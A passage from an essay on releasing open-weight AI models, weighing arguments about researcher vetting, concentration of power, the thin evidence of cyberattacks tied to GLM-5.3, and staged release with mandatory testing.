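Advocates of openness would object that the right-hand column lets a company decide who counts as a legitimate researcher, and that a small laboratory without a well-known institution behind it may never pass the checks. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted by Newsroom America in *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds practical benefits, such as use without an internet connection and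 adaptation to languages that large companies neglect. The public filtered model keeps many of these benefits. Having an independent body do the vetting would partly answer the objection about power, but some people would still have to ask permission.

They can also question how much harm open models do. According to Blog Donweb (2026), Lambert argued in October that the lack of serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release, weakened the case for banning open models. By 30 October, after a wave of critical software flaws that became known as "Black October", he thought that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise, though he saw the strain on the people responding to them as a sign that the system was working (Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*).

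The absence of attributed attacks is weak evidence either way. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* explains that people run open models on their own machines, so it is hard to know how they use them. A surge in disclosed flaws does not show whether open or closed models found them, or whether attackers or defenders benefited more.

Advocates of caution would object to the left-hand column instead. There may be a cheaper method than the $100,000 attack, and comparing the model with an existing one uses one developer's earlier decision to justify the next developer taking the same risk. They could reasonably ask the developer to start with a hosted version of the filtered model, since it can publish the weights later but cannot take them back. Dario Amodei, whose company sells closed models, favours mandatory testing for both open and closed models, which would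 at least mean that developers no longer choose the limits themselves.

Waiting also has a downside, because defenders learn by working with capable models. Thinking Machines favours staged release but wants the stages to move quickly enough for what defenders learn to still be useful. At each stage, it would choose "the most open option the evidence supports". Both sides could accept that rule and still disagree about the filtered model, because they would require different amounts of evidence before publishing its weights.
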